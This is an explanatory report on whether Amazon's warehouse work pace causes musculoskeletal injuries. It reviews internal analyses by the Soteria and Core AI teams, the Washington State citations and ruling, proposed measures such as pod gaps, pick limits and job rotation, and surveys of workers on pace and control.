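In July 2022 the Soteria team proposed a trial of longer pod gaps at robotic sites. Austin Nichols, an economist on the Core AI team, objected that Soteria's findings did not support the trial, and Amazon's safety leaders asked Core AI for an independent analysis. The Senate HELP Committee's *Appendix C* reproduces much of the resulting report and Nichols's later testimony in the Washington case.

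Core AI used data from 58 sites between May 2020 and March 2022, covering about 10.2 million worker-days of picking and 13.9 million of stowing (a worker-day is one person's work on one day). The team compared speed with recordable injuries in three ways, adjusting for age, sex, length of service, site and time of year. The table gives the results, converted to the change in injuries per 100 full-time workers associated with handling 10 more items an hour, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

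| Comparison | Picking | Stowing |
|---|---|---|
| Faster and slower workers | −0.37 (−0.44 to −0.31) | −0.29 (−0.33 to −0.24) |
| Faster and slower days, using site averages | −0.16 (−0.41 to +0.09) | −0.09 (−0.25 to +0.07) |
| Unexpectedly busy and quiet days | −0.14 (−0.58 to +0.31) | −0.12 (−0.36 to +0.13) |

Only the comparison between individual workers gives a clear result. Faster workers had fewer injuries, which contradicts Soteria. Core AI suggested that workers differ in "frailty", defined as an intrinsic likelihood of injury, and that frailer workers also tend to be less skilled and therefore slower. Under this explanation, which economists call selection, the difference in injuries need not come from speed, because the fast and slow groups contain different kinds of people.

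Nichols testified in court that Core AI had cautioned Amazon's safety team that the pattern was "probably not a causal impact". So Amazon's own expert did not think that speeding people up would protect them.

Core AI mainly criticized Soteria for relying on averages for whole sites, which can mislead. If a warehouse hires 300 new workers in one week, its average speed will fall and its injuries may rise, whatever the effect of pace. Amazon's lawyers told the committee that Soteria had been misled by Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within smaller groups.

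The criticism is sound where Soteria compared site averages. It is weaker against the findings on write-ups and time off, which concern individual employees and which Core AI did not re-examine. Core AI's data also began in May 2020, after the steep fall that Soteria was set up to explain.

A third Amazon analysis has the same weakness as the site averages. The company's Business Intelligence team found that injuries and productivity from January 2017 to April 2022 were strongly correlated at robotic sites, but weakly or not at all at several other types of building. This fits the idea that pace does more harm where robots bring the work. But according to the Senate HELP Committee, an Amazon witness called the analysis unreliable because it did not account for changes over time or for how long people had worked there.

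### Why the fastest workers can have the fewest injuries

Simpson's paradox can also affect comparisons between individuals. In an invented example, a warehouse has equal numbers of experienced and new pickers, and management speeds everyone up by 50 items an hour. The injury rates are per 100 full-time workers.

| Group | Items per hour before | Injury rate before | Items per hour after | Injury rate after |
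|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced pickers | 300 | 4 | 350 | 6 |
| New pickers | 200 | 8 | 250 | 10 |
| Whole warehouse | 250 | 6 | 300 | 8 |

The speed-up added 2 injuries per 100 workers among both new and experienced pickers. At that rate, working 100 items an hour faster would add 4 injuries. An analyst who only compared the two groups would conclude that speed protects workers, because the experienced pickers are 100 items an hour faster than the new ones and have 4 fewer injuries, both before and after the change.

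Following the same people through the change would show this, but Core AI could not do so because its data had no identifiers linking a worker's records from one day to the next. It had to treat every worker-day as if it belonged to a different person.

This also left open the possibility of reverse causation, in which an injury makes someone slow. A worker in Pennsylvania who hurt his shoulder unloading boxes told the Senate HELP Committee that he used to make 212 picks an hour and could now make 55. If someone like him reports an injury after slowing down, Core AI's data would show a slow worker getting hurt. The team acknowledged that some people report injuries after they slow down, and that it could not account for those who were slow because of an earlier work injury.

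Core AI also had no data on expected rates. Suppose two stowers each handle 250 items an hour, one with a target of 200 and the other with a target of 300. Only the second is under pressure to hurry. Core AI acknowledges in its report that people with high targets may rush and injure themselves more often per item. Soteria attributed the danger of write-ups to this kind of pressure, so Core AI could not test that explanation with actual rates alone.

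### Busy days and quiet days

The last row of Core AI's results comes from its best attempt to avoid selection bias. The team looked for days when a site's output was far above or below what its staffing and the season predicted. Pickers worked about 20 items an hour faster on the busiest 5% of these days and about 29 slower on the quietest 5%, for reasons that had little to do with who they were. This is an instrumental-variable analysis, which uses an outside event that changes people's speed as a substitute for an experiment.

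In this comparison, the apparent benefit of speed shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Selection would produce roughly this pattern, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out the pace of work as a cause of injuries. For pickers, the confidence interval is consistent with a slowdown of 10 items an hour preventing as many as 0.31 injuries per 100 workers or adding as many as 0.58. If the effect grows in proportion, a slowdown of 40 items an hour could prevent up to 1.25 injuries per 100 workers, about a fifth of Amazon's US injury rate in 2023. Core AI found no evidence of such a benefit, but it could not rule one out.

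A deeper problem with looking at single days is that many musculoskeletal disorders develop slowly. Someone who crushes a finger while rushing will probably report it that day, but someone whose shoulder has been getting worse for four months will report it when the pain becomes too much, which may well be on a quiet day. Core AI's test was therefore weakest for the injuries most likely to come from repetition. Unusually busy days may also be more crowded or involve longer shifts, so even a clear result would not have isolated the effect of speed.

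Core AI found that when the average gap between pods was six seconds longer, pickers had about 0.13 fewer injuries per 100 workers, but stowers had about 0.1 more. Nichols told the court that these results would favour limiting any trial to pickers. He still recommended against Soteria's trial, arguing that slower work might raise injuries, and suggested that Amazon look at paid breaks and other measures instead. This is an odd use of the evidence, because the worry about slower work came from correlations that Nichols had said were probably not causal, and a trial could have tested whether they were.

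Amazon also argues that if speed caused injuries, they should have risen as its deliveries got faster, but its US recordable injury rate fell 28% between 2019 and 2023. Yet Amazon says the faster deliveries came from keeping products closer to customers, not from pushing workers harder. If so, delivery times are a poor measure of how fast pickers have to work.

### The Washington State case

Regulators have also tried to prove in court that Amazon's pace is dangerous. In 2021 and 2022, Washington State's Department of Labor and Industries issued four citations over warehouses in DuPont, Sumner and Kent, alleging that repetitive motions and a fast pace put workers at risk of musculoskeletal disorders. The first three carried fines of $7,000 each. The fourth, for Kent, carried a $60,000 fine because the state classified the violation as wilful, saying Amazon already knew about the hazards from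 the earlier citations. In *Amazon cited for unsafe work practices at Kent fulfillment center*, which announced that fine, the department accused the company of consistently denying any association between pace and injuries.

State investigators spent three days at Kent with video cameras and electronic motion monitors, which they needed a court order to use, according to a Bloomberg article reproduced on the Strategic Organizing Center's *Amazon on Trial* page. They watched more than 50 employees do 12 tasks and found hazards in almost all of the tasks. About 40% of the employees they surveyed had felt pain in the previous week, and two-thirds of those had taken medication for it. These figures are worrying, but without a comparable survey at a slower warehouse, we cannot tell from them how much of the pain came from the pace.

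Amazon appealed, and Judge Stephen Pfeifer of the state's Board of Industrial Insurance Appeals dismissed all four citations in July 2024. According to the Bend Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024), the judge found that Amazon had a robust safety programme and that the state was "unpersuasive" in linking high injury rates to specific jobs. Amazon told Insurance Journal (2024) that the judge found insufficient evidence that its pace of work was hazardous.

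The ruling is a serious defeat for the claim that pace causes injuries, since the state had access to the site, expert witnesses and months of hearings. But the judge ruled that the state failed to prove a hazard, not that the pace is safe. The ruling is also weak evidence about which Amazon team had the better statistics. The transcript published by the Senate HELP Committee shows the judge deciding that the Soteria documents made no sense without Nichols's testimony. He then declined to go past the second page of Core AI's report, saying "I'm not going to be able to comprehend it", and so skipped its methods and results.

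The state's lawyer also objected that Nichols was discussing the wrong part of Soteria. The state wanted to use the findings about the pause in performance measures, whereas Core AI had analysed pods and bins. The judge allowed the testimony anyway.

The state asked the full board to review the ruling, arguing that the level of injuries was far higher than in any other case it had brought. The board refused in October 2024. Amazon's lawyers have written that both the judge and the board accepted Core AI's criticisms of Soteria, but the Bend Bulletin reports that the board's order did not explain its decision. The state said it would appeal to the superior court, which can try the case again using the record from the 2023 hearings.

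Two months later, federal regulators settled their own ergonomics cases against Amazon. The US Department of Labor announced that the company had agreed to ergonomic measures at all its sites to protect workers from back injuries and other musculoskeletal disorders. The settlement does not establish whether the pace of work caused the injuries.

### Repetition and recovery

Ergonomists linked repetitive work to these injuries long before Amazon had robots. Laura Punnett, an ergonomist and epidemiologist at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, said at a Strategic Organizing Center briefing that researchers have for decades cited frequent hazardous motions and too little recovery time as important causes of musculoskeletal disorders. Each reach puts a small load on the same muscles and tendons, which then need time to recover. A faster pace means more loads and less recovery time between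 them.

The state's outside experts had a similar background. In *Declaration of Drs. Harrison Rempel Adamson in Amazon v Sacks* (Harrison, Rempel and Harris-Adamson, 2023), one of the three describes 30 years of work that included reports, accepted by California's compensation appeals board, attributing workers' musculoskeletal disorders to ergonomic hazards. These experts appeared for the state, and Punnett was speaking at an event run by a critic of Amazon. But the basic link between repetition and strain does not depend on any of them, and Amazon's own ergonomists seem to accept it. When planning Project Elderwand, a later attempt to limit repetition, they wrote that fewer motions would change the risk of the job itself, whereas rotating people between jobs only spreads that risk around.

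General ergonomic principles can't determine a safe number of picks per hour, because the risk of injury also depends on weight, posture, reach and rest. Lifting a paperback at waist height 300 times an hour is much easier on the body than lifting a case of drinks from the floor 100 times an hour. An employer could therefore raise the pace and still reduce injuries if it improved the workstation enough. This may be part of what happened at Amazon after 2021.

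### How much of the injury rate comes from pace?

Pace very likely causes some of the injuries. The mechanism is well understood, and injuries fell sharply when Amazon stopped monitoring rates and punishing slow work. Core AI's results are compatible with this, because the fastest workers in a warehouse can have the fewest injuries even if speed harms everyone there.

The size of the effect is much less certain. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many injuries Amazon would prevent by slowing its pickers by, say, 10%. It is also unclear whether write-ups harm workers in ways other than making them work faster, or whether the workers who receive them were already more likely to get hurt.

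Core AI's idea of frailty is probably right in that people differ in how much repetition they can take, but a fast pace can still harm them. A picker with a weak shoulder gets hurt at work because the job strains that shoulder more than it can bear, and a slower job would strain it less. If Core AI is right about frailty, the people most likely to be injured are also the ones Amazon leaves out when it bases its expectations on what most of a site's team can do.

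## What happened when slower work was proposed or tried?

Between 2020 and 2023, Amazon's own teams proposed several ways to reduce injuries, most of which meant slower work or more rest. Amazon did not go ahead with the proposals that would have slowed pickers most. It kept short optional breaks, which hardly affect the pace, and tested more frequent safety meetings. Only two pilots reportedly reduced injuries, one of job rotation and one of the more frequent safety meetings. Amazon has not published enough detail about either pilot for outsiders to judge the result.

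Most of this history comes from the Senate HELP Committee. Its staff saw no internal Amazon messages, so the account of Amazon's reasons comes mostly from what the company's teams wrote down at the time or what its lawyers said later.

### Fewer warnings for slow work

The Soteria team first asked Amazon to keep its pandemic pause on speed-related write-ups while the team continued to study how the write-ups affected safety. The idea was that workers who do not fear a warning have less reason to rush. The team also seems to have asked for a trial of more generous time off at a few sites. Amazon's leaders had rejected both requests by August 2020. According to a Soteria report from that month, they wanted "more granular recommendations" that would reduce injuries without hurting productivity or on-time delivery.

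Amazon now gives a different reason. *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*, by O'Donovan and Gurley in the Washington Post, quotes company spokesperson Kelly Nantel, who said Amazon did not adopt Soteria because an internal team had found its work invalid. But that team, Core AI, began its review in April 2022, at least 20 months after Amazon refused the two proposals, so its criticisms cannot explain the refusals. Core AI also did not re-examine either proposal.

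Amazon also calls Soteria's analysis preliminary, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Ignored Its Own Worker Safety Studies, Senate Report Says* (2024). This is a better reason for caution, since nobody could be sure in 2020 why injuries had fallen. It is also a reason to keep testing, as the team had asked to do.

In August 2020 the team proposed a compromise that would limit automatic write-ups to the slowest 3% of workers instead of the slowest 5%. Amazon told members of Congress that it used the 3% threshold when write-ups resumed in October 2020. It later went back to 5%, as its lawyers confirmed to the committee in 2024. The committee does not report why.

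Nobody has published how the lower threshold affected injuries or output. Both effects were probably small. Workers cannot easily tell whether they are in the bottom 3% or the bottom 5%, because that depends on how fast everyone else is working, so the change may have reduced warnings without much reducing the fear of them.

Washington State's safety regulator, the Department of Labor & Industries, tried to get a similar change in 2022, while its case over the Kent warehouse was pending. In a declaration filed with the *Department's Opposition to Motion to Stay Abatement*, its ergonomist Richard Goggins offered to accept an interim measure under which Amazon would tell all Kent employees that it would not discipline them for failing to "make rate". Goggins added that the department had never asked Amazon to recalculate the algorithms that determine the pace.

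Amazon had told the appeals board that the state, before proving any of its allegations, wanted "nothing short of a fundamental redesign and retrofit" of most of the building. That may describe some of the equipment changes on the state's list, but not a written promise about discipline. Such a promise would also have provided useful evidence, because it would have repeated the 2020 pause at one warehouse without a pandemic.

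### From fewer injuries to more picks

After the refusals, the Soteria team changed what it was trying to achieve. Its original aim was to find out which policies affected injuries and to recommend ways to "sustain or further reduce" injury rates. By August 2020 it was also looking for policies that would "maximize rates/productivity" while keeping the likelihood of injury below a threshold. The change is easiest to see as two optimisation problems:

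before: choose policies that minimise injuries

after: choose policies that maximise the rate, as long as injury risk ≤ a ceiling

For pickers at robotic sites, the team set the limit on injuries at the existing level. It calculated that the rate could then rise 21%, from 282 items an hour to 341, which is 531 more picks over nine hours of work. A faster pace alone would have pushed injuries above the limit, since the team noted that the daily likelihood of injury generally rises with the rate. The solution therefore required seven other changes at the same time. These included increasing unpaid time off by more than 600%, staffing sites at 100% of their planned headcount (26% more than their operating standard at the time), and dramatically increasing write-ups.

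The increase in write-ups is strange, because the same report linked write-ups to a higher risk of injury. Perhaps in the model more write-ups were necessary to push people up to 341, and the extra staff and leave were necessary to offset the harm. The committee's documents do not show whether this is the reason.

If more staff and more leave could offset the injuries caused by 59 extra picks an hour, then by the same model they should have reduced injuries if the rate had stayed at 282. The new goal gave up that entire reduction for higher output.

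These numbers are uncertain. Amazon's chief ergonomist and ergonomics team took no part in the project, and the committee could not tell whether 282 and 341 were actual or expected rates. The Soteria team also ran the analysis for packers and found that they too could go faster, with nearly full staffing and many more write-ups, but it judged the changes infeasible for three common packing jobs. The committee found no evidence that Amazon adopted the picker plan or the packer plan. Amazon says it never used Soteria. That seems true of these two plans, but Amazon used the 3% threshold for a time after the team proposed it and piloted the team's job rotation proposal.

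### Moving pickers to other jobs

Job rotation reduces the time each person spends on one movement. Earlier research at Amazon had suggested a limit of 1,900 picks per shift, but the company declined to set a number and limited the time spent picking instead. It tested this in a Soteria pilot at a warehouse in Washington State from April to June 2021.

Pickers who spent at least a quarter of their shift in another job had 50% fewer musculoskeletal disorders. Their average rate fell 13% at first, from 300 picks an hour to 260, but by the end of the pilot it was higher than at the start. The team asked Amazon's leaders for help with the cost of the temporary dip.

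This is the most encouraging result that Amazon's teams reported, because injuries fell and the loss of speed did not last. But it comes from one site over about three months, and the number of injuries was probably small. For comparison, Goggins counted 119 MSDs across the Kent warehouse in 2021, or about 30 every three months. If a third of those were among pickers, a three-month pilot with Kent's pickers would have involved about ten cases, and a fall from ten to five could easily happen by chance.

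The size of the improvement also depends on how the team counted injuries. Someone who picks for three-quarters of a shift should have about a quarter fewer picking injuries even if each hour of picking is as risky as before. Some injuries may also have happened at the other job instead. If the team counted only injuries at pick stations, up to half of the improvement could come from pickers spending less time there.

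The return to a faster rate also reversed part of the reduction in repetitions. Before the pilot, a picker working at 300 picks an hour for nine hours would make 2,700 picks. With a quarter of the shift spent elsewhere, the total falls to 1,755 at 260 an hour, but only to 2,025 at 300. A total of 2,025 is still a large cut, but it is above the 1,900 that the earlier research had suggested.

Amazon considered extending the pilot to eight more sites in 2022. That May, about 11 months after the pilot ended, it told Washington's appeals board that it was still assessing whether a formal rotation programme was feasible. The committee saw no evidence that the pilot became permanent, and Amazon did not answer its questions about what happened next. However, the US Department of Labor lists some form of rotation among the measures Amazon had put in place at various local sites by December 2024.

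Goggins doubted that rotation would achieve much at Amazon. It works when people move to a job with substantially different physical demands, such as from standing work to seated work, but the inspectors saw no chairs on the warehouse floor at Kent, even at computer stations. Rotation can also do harm if the other job is worse. Goggins thought unloading trailers was so demanding that rotating more people into it would only expose more people to a high risk of injury. The committee does not name the jobs that pickers moved to in the pilot, so it is hard to know whether another warehouse could copy the result.

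### A longer wait between pods

In 2022 the Soteria team proposed a wait of 10 to 15 seconds before each new pod reached a worker's station. Amazon's lawyers described this as "increased use" of pod gapping, so the company could apparently already delay pods.

The effect on speed depends on how many items the worker takes from each pod. If n is the number of picks per pod, t the seconds each pick takes and g the gap in seconds, then:

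rate = 3600n ÷ (nt + g)

A picker who takes 12.8 seconds per item would pick about 281 items an hour with no gap, close to Soteria's figure of 282. With three picks per pod, each pod would take 38.4 seconds. A 10-second gap would raise that to 48.4 seconds and lower the rate to about 223 an hour (3600 × 3 ÷ 48.4). The table shows other cases. The numbers of picks per pod are assumptions, because Amazon has not published them.

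| Picks per pod | No gap | 10-second gap | 15-second gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 281 | 158 | 129 |
| 3 | 281 | 223 | 202 |
| 6 | 281 | 249 | 235 |

Output could therefore fall by 11% to 54%. The loss would be smaller if workers already wait a few seconds for some pods, because the new gap would partly replace that wait.

A pod gap also needs a lower target. If the expected rate stayed at 281 an hour, with three picks per pod and a 10-second gap between pods, a worker would have to make each pick in about 9.5 seconds instead of 12.8. The number of repetitions would not fall. The worker would get a short rest between pods but might well be worse off overall.

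Core AI recommended against the trial on the statistical grounds described earlier, and Amazon followed that advice. The team suggested looking instead for measures that could reduce injuries "without substantially impairing productivity". A pod gap is nearly impossible to approve by that standard, because it works by reducing the number of items people handle.

### A limit of 1,940 picks a shift

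In Project Elderwand, which began around 2021, Amazon's ergonomists studied how many picks a person's lower back could take in a shift, rather than comparing injury records. They estimated that the strain exceeds the recommended level somewhere between 1,690 and 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift, and they proposed a limit of 1,940. With an hour of breaks, that is about 216 picks an hour.

Pickers at robotic sites averaged 2,398 picks a shift in August 2021, and at some sites the number could exceed 3,000. Every robotic-site picker the committee interviewed was expected to work at a rate above the limit.

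The Elderwand team predicted that keeping to 1,940 would reduce the risk of MSDs by 19.1%. This looks like a measured effect, but it is almost certainly just the reduction in picks:

(2,398 − 1,940) ÷ 2,398 = 458 ÷ 2,398 = 19.1%

The team appears to have assumed that injury risk is proportional to the number of picks, so 19.1% fewer picks would mean 19.1% fewer injuries. This may be roughly right, but it needs evidence. Risk could rise slowly at first and then steeply once tired muscles no longer recover. If so, removing the last 458 picks would prevent more than 19.1% of injuries.

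In the same project, the team also found that each additional 100 picks in a shift raises the risk of injury by 0.7% to 0.9%. At that rate, 458 fewer picks would reduce the risk by only about 3% to 4%, much less than the other estimate. The two estimates would agree if the team meant percentage points and started from a risk of roughly 17% to 21%, but that starting risk is several times the annual rate of MSDs that Amazon records. The committee quotes both figures without noting the conflict.

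The team also reported that the average picker exceeded the recommended range by 19.1% to 41.8%, but it calculated the two figures differently. The 41.8% is the excess over 1,690 picks as a share of that limit. The 19.1% is the excess over 1,940 picks as a share of the average worker's picks. As a share of 1,940, it should be 23.6%.

The limit also covers only the lower back. Harrison and colleagues, the state's experts, measured the picking job at Kent and classified it as hazardous for the arms and hands. They recommended using established exposure limits for hand activity and muscle fatigue to set the pace, which might give a different pace.

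To enforce the limit, the Elderwand team wanted to adapt software that already prompted workers to take short breaks. The new version would track each person's picks. If someone was on course to exceed 1,940, it would prompt them to rest and assign no more tasks until the break ended. Workers could not skip the break to catch up, and managers would have no reason to treat it as idleness.

At the average pace, a picker reaches 1,940 picks in about 7.3 hours of work, so the software would have had to impose about 103 minutes of rest over the nine working hours, or 11 minutes in every hour. Faster workers would have rested longer. Amazon would have needed about 24% more hours of picking to ship the same number of items.

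That is a serious drawback, and the team warned of "a huge operational impact" if the software started at 25 sites at once. The team proposed starting with a small "pre-pilot" to measure disruption to the warehouse and any bad effects on workers or customers. It said in advance that the sample would be too small to show whether MSDs fell.

Amazon's later accounts of the outcome do not match this plan. In its public reply to the committee, Amazon says it piloted Elderwand to see whether forced breaks slowed the work and affected MSDs, and that "the intervention was ineffective". Its lawyers told the committee that the software's suggested microbreaks were not effective, and later that the tool "did not work effectively". For the second claim, they cited a witness in the Washington case, who said the software could not enforce the limit because of how it sampled people's work.

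If the witness was right, one piece of software failed to hold workers to 1,940 picks in the pre-pilot, so the pre-pilot could not have shown that such a limit fails to prevent injuries. The witness was also asked whether Amazon had ever enforced the limits in any way, and answered, "Not to the best of my knowledge, no."

O'Donovan and Gurley report that another reason Amazon did not enforce the limit was the possible effect on "customer experience". The committee quotes that phrase from the pre-pilot plan, where it is one of the things the team meant to measure. The plan shows that Amazon was worried about this effect, but it is weaker evidence of why the company finally dropped the idea.

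Amazon's lawyers say that after the pre-pilot the company chose other ways to reduce ergonomic risk. The committee replies that Amazon could have lowered its expected rates even if the software did not work. In early 2023, federal inspectors similarly recommended fewer repetitions or more rest at several Amazon warehouses.

### Optional breaks and safety meetings

Elderwand was meant to adapt break software called Mind & Body Moments, which Amazon still uses in its original form. Once an hour, the screen pauses and offers the worker 30 seconds of stretching, breathing exercises or reflection. By 2021 Amazon had approved the software for more than 450 sites in 12 countries. According to the Elderwand document, these breaks "have not demonstrated any reduction to MSD recordable incident rates".

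The breaks are probably too short to do so. Nine breaks of 30 seconds add up to four and a half minutes a shift, while Elderwand's limit would have required 103 minutes. The table shows how the main proposals would change the number of picks in a nine-hour shift for someone who takes 12.8 seconds per pick. The figure for the pod gap is again based on three picks per pod.

| Measure | Picks per shift | Change | What Amazon did |
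|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,531 | | |
| 30-second break every hour | 2,510 | −1% | Approved it for more than 450 sites |
| 10-second pod gap | 2,008 | −21% | Did not run the trial |
| Elderwand limit | 1,940 | −23% | Tried the software but did not enforce the limit |
| A quarter of the shift in another job | 1,898 | −25% | Ran a pilot, and uses some form of rotation at various sites |
| 15-second pod gap | 1,820 | −28% | Did not run the trial |

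Rotation reduces picking about as much as the pod gap or the limit, but the worker does other useful work in the meantime. This may be why some form of rotation survived.

Even a 30-second break can count against a worker if their speed is still being measured. Harrison and colleagues found minutes of a Kent safety committee meeting from February 2021 in which workers complained that when suggested stretches appeared on their screens, the time counted against their rate or as time off task. The minutes include a note that this time should not count. If it did, the workers under the most pressure had the strongest reason to skip the stretches.

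In 2022 Core AI suggested an alternative to the pod gap: a trial of more paid breaks or more flexible unpaid time off, which was close to what Soteria had asked for two years earlier. It soon dropped this and proposed more frequent WorkingWell huddles. These are short meetings during the shift, held every four weeks, where workers watch a video about lifting, stretching, diet or mindfulness.

In 2023 Amazon tested a huddle every two weeks for people in their first six months, and concluded that it reduced their recordable musculoskeletal disorders (MSDs). The committee calls the measure woefully insufficient and does not know whether it continued after the pilot. New workers are a sensible group to focus on, and the positive result still deserves some weight, but nobody outside Amazon can say how much without knowing the size of the effect and the design of the trial.

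A member of Core AI described the huddles as a form of paid break. But one extra short meeting a month adds almost no rest, so any benefit probably came from what people learned. Harrison and colleagues argued in 2022 that training of this kind has little or no effect on injuries, which would make Amazon's result surprising. Some workers told the Senate committee they could not use the advice at the speed Amazon required. One said lifting a box as the video showed could take two minutes, and that "no one can take that much time".

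### Better equipment instead of slower work

Amazon has responded to proposals for slower work mainly by making each movement easier. Besides the software that directs people to shelves at a comfortable height, Amazon lists adjustable workstations, redesigned packing stations and carts that adjust their own height, though it has installed some of these only at certain sites. The National Safety Council, a US safety organisation, has published a case study of a technology Amazon developed in 2023 to reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders at robotic sites.

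The state's experts agreed with much of this approach. In 2022 they recommended that Amazon program its system to store heavy items about 30 inches above the floor and keep the highest and lowest shelves for light ones. Goggins called changes to equipment and the workplace the most effective solutions. But the experts also wanted Amazon to control the pace of work, because new equipment can let people work so fast that they lose the equipment's benefit.

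At Kent, Amazon introduced a height-adjustable platform, attached to a conveyor, so that workers unloading trailers would not have to bend and stretch as much. Workers using it lifted an average of 15.6 boxes a minute, which was much faster than those with a step stool and above the highest rate that the standard US lifting formula allows for any length of time. The platform was also so small that people twisted their backs instead of moving their feet. Goggins concluded that the platform would reduce injuries if Amazon made it larger and people lifted at a more reasonable pace.

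## Does it matter to people whether they or the machine set the pace?

People usually find a job easier when they decide when to start the next task, even if they do the same amount of work. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether they also make fewer mistakes. People would rather leave some decisions to a machine, such as who does which task, provided the machine makes them well. The evidence comes partly from surveys, which cover real shifts but cannot isolate the effect of control. Experiments isolate it better but last minutes rather than hours.

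### What warehouse workers report

In 2023, Gutelius and Pinto of the University of Illinois Chicago surveyed 1,484 frontline workers from 451 Amazon sites. *Pain Points* (Gutelius and Pinto, 2023) reports that 41% felt pressure to work faster always or most of the time, and another 34% sometimes did (the report's summary gives 30%). Keeping up with the pace was hard for 45%. The job left 49% with moderate or severe physical exhaustion, and the same share had moderate or severe pain in a leg, knee or foot. In the previous month, 69% had taken unpaid time off because of pain or exhaustion.

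These workers chose to take part after the researchers advertised on Facebook to people who listed Amazon as their employer or lived near its warehouses. Participants were offered a chance to win one of fifteen $175 gift cards. The researchers weighted the answers to match the sex and race of Amazon's workforce, but this would not correct the results if people with sore backs were more likely to take a survey about their job. The funders included Oxfam America and the National Employment Law Project, both critics of conditions at Amazon.

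The comparisons within the sample are more informative than the overall percentages, because every group came through the same advertisements.

| Felt pressure to work faster | Burned out | Injured at some point at Amazon | Moderate or severe exhaustion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always or most of the time | 78% | 53% | 74% |
| Sometimes | 45% | 38% | 40% |
| Rarely | 23% | 28% | 28% |
| Never | 15% | 26% | 15% |

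The differences are large, but they don't show that pressure caused the injuries. The question about pressure is about the job as it is now, while the injury could have happened years ago. Someone who hurt a shoulder and became slower may feel more pressure as a result. People who are unhappy at work may also give more negative answers to every question.

The survey's closest measure of control over timing is a question about breaks. Of those surveyed, 49% could take a break when they needed one and 44% could not. Among people who had trouble taking breaks, 47% had been injured, compared with 36% of the others. Because of the rate, 23% of respondents always or usually had trouble finding time to use the toilet, and another 31% sometimes did.

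Answers also varied by type of building. In fulfilment centres, 47% of respondents found it hard to keep up, compared with 31% in sortation centres, where workers sort finished parcels by destination. For moderate or severe exhaustion, the figures were 53% and 30%. Self-selection alone is unlikely to explain these gaps, unless unhappy workers were keener to answer in fulfilment centres than in sortation centres. But Gutelius and Pinto did not compare robotic fulfilment centres with traditional ones, so their results cannot show how much robots contribute.

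Amazon's workers also reported closer monitoring than other warehouse workers. In the Amazon survey, 77% said the technology could detect, always or most of the time, whether they were actively working. In a separate survey of hourly workers across the industry, 47% said the same. The gap was smaller for workers who reported having their pace ranked against that of co-workers, at 58% in the Amazon survey and 46% in the industry survey. The two surveys used different answer scales, which Gutelius and Pinto had to merge, so small differences between them mean little.

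Some of the answers were favourable to Amazon. Most workers (61%) said they could meet the required work rate without risking their safety or health, and 64% said the company treated safety as a high priority. A quarter thought the job had improved their physical health, though 40% thought it had harmed it. Some 36% thought Amazon used electronic monitoring mainly to develop workers' skills, while 45% thought it was mainly used to control or discipline them.

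Oxfam's *Amazon and Walmart's excessive warehouse surveillance erodes workers’ rights* draws on the same 1,484 Amazon workers, so it does not independently confirm these findings, but it also covers Walmart. Supply Chain 247's *The Harsh Reality for Amazon and Walmart Warehouse Workers* gives the Walmart sample as 444 and reports that about 40% of workers said monitoring added to the pressure to move faster, even at a greater risk of injury. According to MHL News' *Report Questions Warehouse Worker Safety Due to Excessive Surveillance* (2024), 54% at Amazon and 57% at Walmart said their rate made it hard to use the toilet. The Amazon figure includes the 31% for whom this was only sometimes true.

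The Strategic Organizing Center's 2021 survey recruited respondents in much the same way as the Chicago survey, so the same kind of person may have answered both. Their agreement is therefore weaker support than it appears.

Workers who accept the pace do not necessarily like it. Vallas and Kronberg, who combined interviews with survey data, found that digital surveillance at Amazon left workers feeling alienated and exploited. But Amazon can also hire people in precarious situations, many of whom clearly consented to the same practices. Workers' tolerance for a fast pace may depend on what other work they can get and on what they did before. Some of the forum posts that George Mason University describes came from people who preferred a robotic site to an older one, even though the robotic site had higher targets.

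### The demand-control model

Psychologists' standard account of why control might matter comes from Robert Karasek, who proposed in 1979 that strain at work depends on how much the job demands and how much control the worker has over how to meet those demands. Fast work should produce the most strain when the worker has little control. When the worker has a lot of control, it can be absorbing, as it often is for a surgeon or a chef. Slow work with little control, such as watching a machine that rarely fails, is more likely to be dull.

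The model has two versions, which make different predictions. In the simpler one, demands add to strain and control subtracts from it:

strain = a × demands − b × control

Here a and b are positive numbers, and extra control helps a slow worker exactly as much as a fast one. In the other version, control also acts as a buffer, so that it weakens the effect of the demands themselves:

strain = a × demands − b × control − c × demands × control

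One more unit of demand now adds a − c × control to the strain, which is less for someone with more control. If this version is right, higher targets do more harm when workers have less control, so a company that raises its targets has more reason to give workers control. Distinguishing the two versions requires a study that varies both demands and control.

Earlier experiments on pace mostly varied how demanding it was. *The impact of working with an automated guided vehicle on boredom* (Hosseini, Le Blanc and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2011 assembly experiment by Bosch and colleagues, in which people produced more at a higher pace but made more mistakes. In a 2020 experiment by Roy and Edan on handing over objects, a high pace did not necessarily make people more productive.

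A robot's movements can be stressful in themselves. Van Dijk, Baltrusch and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of human autonomy and robot work pace on perceived workload*, cite two experiments from 2010 in which faster-moving robots increased people's mental workload, fear and surprise. The faster robots may also have put people under more time pressure, so it is hard to know whether participants disliked hurrying or having a robot arm move quickly beside them.

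### Speed, timing and variety

Bringing pods to pickers usually changes the speed of the work, who controls its timing and how varied the tasks are, all together. A worker who complains about "the pace" could mean any of these, and each has a different remedy.

Control over timing can matter even when speed and variety stay the same. Suppose a picker has to make ten picks in two minutes, or one every 12 seconds. Easy picks take 8 seconds, awkward ones take 14, and the two kinds alternate, so the ten picks take 110 seconds in all.

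If the picker can start each pick as soon as the last one ends, the work takes 110 seconds and leaves 10 seconds for a rest. If the machine instead releases an item every 12 seconds, the picks and movements are the same, but the picker has to wait 4 seconds after the first easy pick. The first awkward pick then runs 2 seconds over, which delays the next easy one and cuts the wait after it to 2 seconds. In total, the picker spends 12 seconds waiting, in pieces of 2 to 4 seconds that are too short to be a useful pause, and misses the target by 2 seconds.

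An actual pick station is less rigid than this, because the worker's scan ends each task. But this shows why a short queue of pods could help a picker without reducing the hourly rate. A longer gap between pods reduces speed, but the software still sets the timing. Rotation, which Amazon tried in its 2021 pilot, adds variety but may not give the worker more control over either job.

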